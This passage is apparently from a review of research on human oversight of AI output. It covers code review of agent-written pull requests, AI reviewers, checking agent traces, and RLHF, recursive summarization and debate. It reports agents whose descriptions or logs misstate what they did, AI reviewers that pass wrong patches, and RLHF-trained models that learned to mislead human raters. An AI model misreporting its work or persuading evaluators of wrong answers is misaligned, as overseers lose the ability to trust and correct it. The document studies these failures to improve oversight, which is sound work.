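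Projects accepted 28% of the flagged pull requests and 80% of the others. More than half of the flagged pull requests came from Copilot, and projects accepted only 3% of those. Many were probably unfinished work that nobody intended to merge, so the gap is not clear evidence that reviewers notice bad descriptions and reject the changes. Gong and colleagues still find a link between mismatches and rejection after adjusting for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But projects accepted most of the flagged pull requests from the other four agents: about 62%, compared with about 82% of those agents' other pull requests, calculated from the paper's figures.

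### Who reviews AI-written changes

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found that 61% received no review. Many human-written pull requests also go unreviewed, so a fairer comparison covers only repositories (shared code bases) that had both kinds. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

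| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Received any review | 71% | 65% |
| Received a review from at least one person | 30% | 31% |
| Received reviews only from people | 6% | 17% |
| Share of people's comments that were instructions to an AI agent | 26% | 2% |

People were about equally likely to take part in reviewing AI-written and human-written pull requests, but their comments differed. About a quarter of their comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed check. Excluding these instructions and routine commands to other software, people wrote 43 comments per 100 AI-written pull requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones. The remaining comments range from detailed criticism to "lgtm", short for "looks good to me".

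The counts don't show whether an instruction to an agent followed from careful reading. It may have, since someone who asks for a bug fix must have found the bug. But the instruction may also have come from the person who originally requested the change, in which case nobody else has necessarily looked at it.

Programmers say they review AI-written code more strictly than human-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) reported a survey of 239 people with code review experience, who answered the same questions about both.

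| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| What most often convinces them to approve: reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| What most often convinces them to approve: tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would block approval if they couldn't verify one part in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would stop reviewing if it was unclear who was responsible for the code | 14.6% | 29.3% |

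More respondents said they run or inspect tests for AI-written code (65%) than for human-written code (52%), but fewer accept passing tests as sufficient reason to approve AI-written code. That makes sense if the same agent wrote the code and the tests, because both can rest on the same mistaken assumption. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Respondents also ranked reading the description lower for AI-written code among the activities that take up their time.

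These answers are self-reports, and asking about human and AI authors side by side may have encouraged people to report a difference. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. If this is typical, complex code may be a greater risk in review than misplaced trust in AI.

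### A company that doubled its output

The company that He and colleagues studied sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers obtained records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21 a month in early 2025. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised each developer's output by about 46%, but the size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

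Review did not keep up as the company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Because the total tripled, the drop in these percentages understates the increase in code that went in without a close look. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, the percentages imply roughly the following numbers.

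| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number approved without a comment nearly tripled. These approvals are harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have read the diff closely and found nothing wrong, or may have only glanced at the description. The typical reviewer's commented reviews stayed at about three a month while their silent approvals doubled, which suggests that reviewers were short of time.

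AI-labelled changes that people reviewed received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge, than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

### Why the company's data don't show more defects

The records show no clear sign that thinner review let more bugs through. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes, while producing only 1.8 times as much overall. Some of those fixes may have been for old bugs that AI had made easier to fix, but the researchers had no bug reports to check this.

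They therefore checked what happened after each change was merged. A change's author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same code base within seven days if the change was AI-labelled (the overall rate was 45.5%). On its own, this looks like evidence that AI-written code needs more repairs.

The researchers then made the same comparison for new features. Buggy code gives its author no obvious reason to start building something new, so if bugs explained the extra fixes, new features should not have increased as well. But new features followed AI-labelled changes 4.8 points more often. Researchers call this a placebo comparison because, like a dummy pill in a drug trial, it shows how much of a difference appears without the suspected cause. The difference for new features was almost as large as the difference for fixes, probably because people who use AI a lot open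 more pull requests of every kind. The researchers estimate the remaining difference at 0.3 points, well within what chance would produce.

This check can't rule out a modest rise in defects. The reported p-value (0.78) implies a margin of error of about two points either way, so the true difference could be as high as two points or slightly more. The researchers also counted only fixes by the same author and couldn't tell whether a fix touched the same files. The comparison missed bugs that a colleague fixed or that surfaced a month later.

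A more basic problem is that a count of fixes, like any count of reported errors, can stay low because people check less. Nobody would open a fix for the charity's missing permission check until a donor lost an account or someone reread the function. He and colleagues conclude that they found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality but can't exclude hidden downsides, and their data don't support a stronger conclusion.

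### AI reviewers as a remedy

The company filled much of the gap with AI reviewers, which reviewed 19% of pull requests at first and 84% by the end. Whether they make up for the missing human reviews depends on which problems they catch.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. AI reviewers made 88,011 code suggestions, of which developers adopted 16.6%. People made 25,673, of which developers adopted 56.5%. Developers therefore adopted about as many suggestions from AI (14,600) as from people (14,500), but they rejected or ignored about 73,000 from AI, compared with about 11,000 from people.

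AI and human reviewers also made different kinds of comments. Over 95% of AI comments proposed an improvement or reported a defect. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments asked for an explanation, such as "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" A reviewer at the charity would need to ask that kind of question about the permission check.

AI reviewers may also not be independent. The projects had only 928 conversations in which an AI reviewer commented first on AI-written code, and in 94% of them the reviewer was the same agent that wrote the code. If an agent deleted the permission check because it misunderstood the function, it may misunderstand it again when reviewing the change.

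*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 45% of pull requests when only AI systems had commented and 68% when only people had. It concludes that AI should assist human reviewers instead of replacing them. That may be good advice, but the merge rates are poor evidence for it. People may choose to review changes they already want, and a reviewer that stops bad changes would also lower the merge rate. The paper links abandonment to noisy AI comments, based on 98 abandoned pull requests in which few comments mentioned serious problems. That link is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how noisy the comments were on merged pull requests.

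A controlled test gives a better idea of what AI reviewers miss. In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*) gave three Claude models 90 patches (proposed fixes) that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used website-building tool. All 90 had passed the original tests. The researchers classified 55 as wrong, nearly all because they failed a stricter set of tests, and 35 as correct. Each model could read the code and run its own tests, and it reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. The table shows how many of the wrong patches each model approved.

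| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

More effort helped, but every model at every setting passed at least 45% of the wrong patches. The models rarely rejected correct patches. Opus rejected two of the 35 at each setting.

An AI reviewer is still useful. Suppose 167 of 1,000 incoming patches are wrong, about the rate the researchers cite for Django patches that pass the original tests. Opus at medium effort would stop 88 of them and reject about 48 good ones, at a cost of about nine cents per review. Wrong patches would make up 9% of those it approved, down from 17% of those submitted. A team that treated its approval as proof of correctness would still merge 79 wrong patches.

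At low effort, the reviewers sometimes skipped the evidence. Opus ran no tests in 23 of its 90 low-effort reviews, and it passed 18 patches, six of them wrong, without recording any reasoning. Remembering the official fixes may also have made its reviews less reliable. Django's code is public, and Opus could reproduce many of the fixes from the problem report alone. At medium effort, it passed wrong patches more often when it remembered the whole fix than when it remembered only part (64% compared with 27%). It may have compared the patch with the fix it remembered instead of checking what the patch did, though those problems may also have been harder.

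Many of the reviewers' mistakes were errors of judgment about defects they had found. Across all the settings, the three models passed wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the comments identified the defect that made the patch wrong. People who check only the verdict miss these warnings, which they could act on if they also read the comments on passed patches.

Some of those passes may have been reasonable. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the problem report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so a reviewer could notice the gap and fairly decide that it didn't matter. Of the six patches where the report clearly did require it, Opus passed only one at medium or high effort, but six is a very small sample. Claude Opus 5.5 itself made these classifications and helped judge which comments named the defect. No person validated them. Two of the three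 authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI review to decide which changes go through, so they had little to gain from finding that such reviews are a weak safeguard.

### Tools that point reviewers to the right lines

Another approach keeps a person in the review but tells them where to look. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, July 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system that Meta began rolling out to its engineers in spring 2026. One part, Spotlight, picks out the few regions of a diff that most need attention and explains why. Another part looks for drift, a gap between what the developer asked for and what the agent did.

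To measure drift, ARCTIC infers the developer's aims from sources such as the conversation with the coding agent. It then summarizes the diff without using the agent's description and scores how far this summary differs from those aims. In the charity's case, the developer had asked only for validation, and a faithful summary of the diff would mention the deleted permission check, so the score should be high. This is a better check than reading the agent's description, although it fails if the new summary also leaves out the deletion. On 118 test changes, ARCTIC's rating on a five-level drift scale matched a human judge's 64% of the time, and most of its errors were by one level.

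Spotlight addresses a weakness in Meta's existing AI reviewer, which commented too much on style. Only 2% of the AI's comments were about security, compared with 19% of human reviewers' comments. The gap is partly due to sampling, because the human sample included only comments that led to a code change. Among the AI comments that engineers acted on, 20% were about security.

In a test on 208 changes with a known problem, one of Spotlight's top five findings pointed to the right place in 9.8% of them, compared with 3.0% for the existing reviewer. The test may understate Spotlight's performance because it counted only problems that human reviewers had commented on, so Spotlight got no credit for any real bugs it found that they had missed.

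Meta also uses ARCTIC to decide when a change can skip another person's review. If drift is low and Spotlight finds nothing, the author can vouch for the change and merge it. But Spotlight found nothing in 42% of the changes with a known problem, and the paper's overall score implies that it found nothing in roughly 62% of the clean ones. If one change in five has a problem, Spotlight finding nothing lowers the chance of a problem only from 20% to about 14%. A low drift score should lower it further, but the paper doesn't report how the two perform together.

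So far, Meta has traced no defects to these self-reviewed changes. Engineers later undid 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Maddila and colleagues call this acceptable for an early version. The paper doesn't give the number of self-reviewed changes, and one reversal in 300 would give the same rate, so the difference could be due to chance. But the system had rated these changes as low-risk, so one would expect engineers to undo fewer of them than usual.

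The paper also doesn't test whether reviewers who see the highlighted regions find more bugs. Highlights could save them from searching hundreds of routine lines, or could lead them to skip the rest of the code. At the charity, a reviewer who focused on the new validation code might approve the change without looking at the two deleted lines above it.

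## AI agents: checking finished work from a record of its steps

The person who gave an AI agent its task may have a trace of its steps, which most people who review a pull request don't have. People often start an agent, do something else and come back to a finished answer, so they have to judge from the trace whether the agent did the job properly.

### What the agent wrote and what it only chose

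Suppose a parent asks an agent how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits a year. The agent opens websites, reads the prices and calculates the savings. Afterwards, the parent can typically see the following.

| On the screen | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Final answer and a short account of how the agent reached it | The agent wrote it |
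| Plan, reasons for each step, summaries between steps | The agent wrote them |
| Actions taken and addresses visited | Software recorded them, though the agent may have worded the descriptions |
| Screenshots and page text | The websites supplied them, but the agent chose the pages |
| Anything the agent changed, such as a file or a shopping cart | The agent made the change, and the parent can inspect the result directly |

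None of these is a fully independent check. A screenshot is good evidence of what a page contained, but if the agent never opened the official price list, no screenshot will show it, and the parent would have to visit the aquarium's website. A coding agent's test results are similarly limited because, although they are a real record, the agent usually chose the tests.

An agent's claim to have verified something is also hard to confirm from the trace. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), human annotators judged whether agents had actually verified their work. The annotators' agreement was 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

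In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web-browsing agents. The average run had 12 steps, and a person needed only about three of them to check the answer. The rest were mostly homepages, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Links to the pages are quicker to read than the full record of steps, but a link may open a page without the filters the agent applied, so the user has to repeat the search.

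### Three studies of people reading traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience with agents.

In the first study, the researchers planted no errors. Participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan or take over its browser. The table leaves out runs that ended because of technical problems or ran out of time.

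| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate the savings from aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In six runs of the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two of the 12 participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. One happened to be watching at that moment, and Magentic-UI had prompted the other. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

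The one wrong pizza order shows the danger of reading only the agent's text. The participant had added two side dishes and believed the log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held two.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays. The Flowchart display was a diagram of the agent's main actions. The Citation display was a written justification with links to screenshots. The Specification display listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged finished runs and could still open the full trace. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

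| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is uncertain because each display was tested on different tasks, and a gap of six answers could be due to chance. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Any sensible plan for the aquarium task includes looking up the youth price, and a flowchart of that plan may look the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

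For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the Specification display. It marked each requirement with a green check, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant text and screenshots in the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The counts again follow from the paper's figures, and confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

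| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people stopped rejecting two right answers. They caught no more errors than before.

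The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful warning. That difference disappeared with the new interface. The green check marks may have contributed. The researchers placed them by hand, following the agent's trace even where it was wrong, so a check mark could repeat the agent's mistake.

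With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real gain in accuracy, and the time saving is uncertain. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have made the difference between the two interfaces smaller than it would be in everyday use.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with 14 participants. Their system, HANSEL, reopens the pages an agent relied on, with the filters still in place. Among people who submitted correct answers, average time fell from 168 seconds without HANSEL to 130 with it. Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. But when the agent was wrong, participants reached the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that chance could explain.

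### Tests that could not expose the defect

People may also check actively and still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

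The researchers distinguished three kinds of oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how confident people were in the result and how thoroughly they thought they had checked it.
- Behavioral oversight is what they did, such as reading the code, running tests or questioning the agent.
- Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. Of the 43 they left in place, 34 had a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5.

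One task, Billing, was to write a function that adds up what each gym member owes. Approved charges increase the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't affect it. The agent's code ignored refunds, as if they were cancelled charges. Here are three tests a participant might have tried, with invented amounts.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
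| A $40 charge and a cancelled $25 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

The cancellation test covers a real requirement, but the code passes it. Of the three tests, only the refund test reveals the fault. A person could run the other two repeatedly and become more confident in code that overcharges people. Reading the code could also reveal the problem, if the reader compared how it handles refunds with the instructions.

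Billing was the easiest of the six tasks. The others needed equally specific evidence.

| Task | Silent defect | What would expose it | Fixed | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | Two classes where one starts as the other ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Drops people who attend more than one class | One person checked into two classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
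| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first reading instead of its latest | Two readings for one machine, out of order | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waitlist | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest one made | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Tags | Separates "HIIT" from "hiit" in the final sort | The same tag with different capitals | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

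Participants' confidence hardly varied across tasks, while the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%, so no one could have told from confidence alone which tasks had gone badly.

Dissanayake and colleagues also worked out where the checking failed in the 43 missed cases:

- In 6, the person ran only the required checks.
- In 23, they did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code.
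- In 5, they tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered.
- In 5, they produced output that showed the defect and didn't recognize it.
- In 4, they recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

In 34 of the 43 cases, the person never produced the evidence that would have settled the question. In 28 of those 34, they had done more checking than the study required.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. The rate of extra checks stayed at about 91%, but participants became better at recognizing defects. Their checks also seemed better aimed, although that change could be due to chance. However, participants had just learned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong, and ordinary users rarely get such prompt feedback.

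Counting activity would have been misleading in another way, since people who fixed a silent defect spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of that time must have gone into the repair. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful than their confidence. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other generally felt they had been more thorough on the one they fixed.

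These were short exercises with planted defects, and one participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes. The results therefore don't show how often professional programmers miss defects in their own projects.

### Developers' rules of thumb

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents regularly. Much of their oversight happened before the agent started, when they wrote instructions, agreed on a plan and split large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched an agent work. Most of what they described was review of finished work, for which they relied on four rules of thumb:

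- If the plan looks right, the agent probably did the right thing.
- If the tests pass, the code is correct.
- A quick look will reveal anything seriously wrong.
- When the subject is unfamiliar, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more when both agreed, although similar agents can make the same mistake.

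Not everyone worked this way. One developer read and approved every line of code going into a larger system, because colleagues would ask how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes, which seems fine if nobody will depend on them. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as a necessary response to having more output than anyone can read, not as laziness.

The developers' rules are still unreliable. All the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* passed their checks, so a developer who followed the rule about tests would have accepted every one. Developers who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects check least where they are least able to spot mistakes. In the same experiment, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

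The interviews can't show how common these habits are, because 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and participants mostly gave agents small tasks. Skipping the trace is probably riskier when an agent works for hours.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent takes over a task, the person practises it less and follows the details less closely, and so lacks the attention and skill to catch a rare and serious error. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because better automation leaves operators less able to step in.

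The argument makes two claims, one about attention and one about skill, and the evidence for the first is stronger. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of research on automated systems, and on reports of "approval fatigue" among people who repeatedly authorize an agent's actions. *Looks Fine to Me* adds some new evidence. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. One success may have been enough to make them relax, but those 11 cases came from six people, so the result is only suggestive.

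The evidence that overseeing agents erodes skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of skill loss with other automated systems, developers' own accounts, and a brain-activity study of people who wrote essays with a language model. The essay writers showed lower brain connectivity, but writing an essay is a different task from overseeing an agent, and lower connectivity doesn't prove a loss of skill. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often used agents were no worse at fixing defects than people who seldom did. That comparison is weak evidence because the two groups may have differed from the start. A better test would follow the same people for months, have some of them regularly work without an agent, and give everyone planted errors to find.

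The most speculative part of the argument is a feedback loop. If a company trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favor confident, skimmable reports, which would make careful review even less likely. The paper supports one link by citing research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. Nobody has shown the whole loop in operation, and the paper calls it "potential".

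People may adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues object that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes many actions that the user must follow and authorize, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn. These differences will make adapting harder, but people may still succeed. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved within a single session once they saw what they had missed, though in ordinary use people may never learn about the errors they approved.

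Better explanations and logs may not solve the problem, because reading an explanation takes the same attention that people are losing, and the explanation may be wrong. The green check marks in the Magentic-UI study are an example.

### Knowing which evidence would settle the question

A reader with access to the whole trace also needs to know which parts matter. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed agent runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it, so about 63% of the failed runs (0.72 × 0.88) contained an unused warning. These figures describe AI agents, but a person reading the same traces would have to find the same warnings.

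No single routine would find all the errors. In 44 of the runs, an agent was supposed to verify the work and did so badly. Depending on the case, it needed to trace a claimed fact to its source, check the actual state of a file or website, or compare the task with what the user had asked for.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, watched 20 people review finished agent runs, each of which contained an error. People who looked only at the output recognized the failure in 1 of 10 sessions. Those who compared different sources, such as the original request and the output, recognized it in 17 of 23. In one task, the agent had to check that three job applicants were based in Europe, and it accepted a fictional place as European. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, and assumed the run had worked.

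The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of cross-checking, because participants chose their own methods and the more careful ones may have compared more sources. Since every run was faulty, someone who rejected everything would also have scored 100%.

In half of the sessions, Wu and colleagues gave people a diagram of the agent's steps, generated from the trace. People recognized the failure in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it. It helped most when the agent had sent two groups of articles to the wrong destinations, a mistake visible in the diagram (5 of 6 with it, 1 of 6 without). It made little difference when the agent had screened job applicants (3 of 6 with it, 2 of 6 without), because a diagram of the screening process doesn't reveal that a place is fictional. A diagram shows which steps an agent took but is poor evidence of whether it got the facts right,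 which may also explain why Flowchart did poorly in the Magentic-UI study.

The parent with the aquarium question therefore doesn't need to read every step. The youth price and the discount for Washington residents can both change the answer, and the parent can look them up on the aquarium's website. But a parent who has never bought tickets there may not know about the resident discount, and a list of completed steps won't include it if the agent never considered it.

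## Judging AI models without reading the underlying material

The parent with the aquarium question has one answer to check, but a company training an AI model needs people to judge many thousands, and their judgments change how the model behaves. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, then adjusts the first model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

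Suppose a rater has to choose between two summaries of a study of a school reading program:

- **Summary A:** "The program raised reading scores by 12 points in all six schools."
- **Summary B:** "Reading scores rose by 12 points in four schools. The other two dropped out before the final test."

Summary B is correct. A rater with the study open could confirm this in a minute, but a rater who sees only the summaries may prefer A, which is shorter and sounds more definite.

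A reward model typically gives each answer a score, r, and treats the probability that a rater prefers A to B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If 60% of raters without the study choose A, the reward model learns to score A about 0.4 higher than B, because ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. If 90% of raters with the study choose B, it learns to score A about 2.2 lower than B. With the same two summaries, the scores therefore push the summarizing model toward false certainty when raters lack the study and away from it when they have it.

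Hiring more raters would not fix this, because averaging over a large group cancels out random errors but not the raters' shared preference for definite statements. Without the study, even a thousand raters would only measure that preference more precisely.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge a model's answers, and compared the model before and after training on human feedback. The training was not intended to make the model misleading, but it made the model more convincing without making it better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems.

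### Summarizing books in pieces

One response is to split the work until each piece is small enough for a rater to check. OpenAI tried this with a version of GPT-3 in the 2021 paper *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Reading a whole novel to judge one summary takes many hours, so the researchers divided each book into sections. The model summarized each section, then summarized groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book.

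As a made-up example, a 100,000-word novel might be split into 100 sections of 1,000 words, each with a 100-word summary. The model then summarizes these summaries in groups of ten, reducing each group's 1,000 words to 100. It summarizes the ten results, again 1,000 words in total, to produce the final summary. No rater has to read more than about 1,000 words and a summary of them. Anyone who doubts a sentence in the final summary can trace it back through the earlier summaries to the section it came from.

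However, above the lowest level, the rater compares a summary with other summaries instead of the book. Suppose the second chapter of a detective novel mentions that the gardener is left-handed, which solves the murder 300 pages later. A good summary of that chapter could leave this out. Raters higher up never see the detail, so even if every rater does the job well, they would approve a final summary that cannot explain the ending. If an important detail has a 90% chance of surviving each of three levels, its chance of surviving all three is 73% (0.9³).

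OpenAI still needed people to read whole books to judge the final summaries. They read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries on a seven-point scale. The best model's summaries scored a 6 only 5% of the time and a 5 another 15% of the time, while summaries written by people averaged about 6. Many of the model's summaries read like a list of events without the connections between them.

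Current models can process a whole novel at once, so they can summarize it without this method. But the summary is as hard as before to judge for a rater who hasn't read the book.

### Debates with verified quotations

Another approach gives somebody a reason to point out omissions. In a debate, two people or AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides who is right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using hard multiple-choice questions, reduced to two choices each, about stories several thousand words long. Experienced human debaters read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted from it.

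The researchers compared debate with what they call consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters and stories from the same collection. Its baseline was a judge who answered without help.

| Debaters | Judges | Accuracy in the comparison condition | Accuracy with debate |
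|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 74% (one expert) | 84% |
| AI models | People | 60% (no help) | 88% |
| AI models | Weaker AI models | 48% (no help) | 76% |

The first row is the hardest test for debate, because those judges had help in both conditions. A judge with neither the story nor any help can do little better than guess, so almost any honest information about the story would produce some of the gain in the other two rows.

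This design depends on verified quotations. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a program marked whether each quotation appeared word for word in the story. Without that mark, a debater could invent a line, the opponent could deny that it existed, and the judge would be unable to tell who was right.

The mark doesn't show whether a quotation is fair. For example, a judge may have to decide whether a ship's captain plans to return. One debater quotes the captain's promise, "I'll be back by nightfall," and the program correctly verifies it. But the sentence before it reads, "He told the guard what the guard wanted to hear." A single expert arguing for the wrong answer would leave that sentence out, and the judge wouldn't know. In a debate, the opponent has a strong reason to quote it, just as an opposing lawyer has a reason to find the decision that a brief omits.

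The errors in the 2023 study fit this explanation. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the judges' errors in consultancy to experts obscuring the relevant evidence, and more skilled experts would presumably obscure it better. They attribute 46% of the errors in debate to mistakes by the honest debater, which should become rarer with skill. Khan and colleagues likewise found that judges became more accurate as the AI debaters became more persuasive.

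Debate doesn't always help, though. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found no benefit. With a single turn, nobody can reply to a selective quotation. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. The judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. When everyone had the same information, the results were mixed. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the judge evidence, and less from the arguing itself.

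In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) brought the method closer to real training by training the debaters to win. An AI judge then answered reading questions more accurately. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge did not improve its accuracy. This is encouraging because the danger in the reading-program example is that training rewards whatever persuades the rater.

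*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 paper by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, replaced the unfamiliar stories with claims about COVID-19, on which the judges already had opinions. People judged the claims about 10% more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after hearing from one. Those with mainstream beliefs gained 15%, and skeptics gained 5%. Debate can therefore help people who already have a view, though it helped least those whose views were most often wrong.

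*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, addresses arguments so long and tangled that the honest side knows there is a flaw but can't find it. In their method, one AI system breaks its argument into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. They prove that the honest side can win without using far more computation than its opponent, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. It isn't yet known whether real arguments meet that condition.

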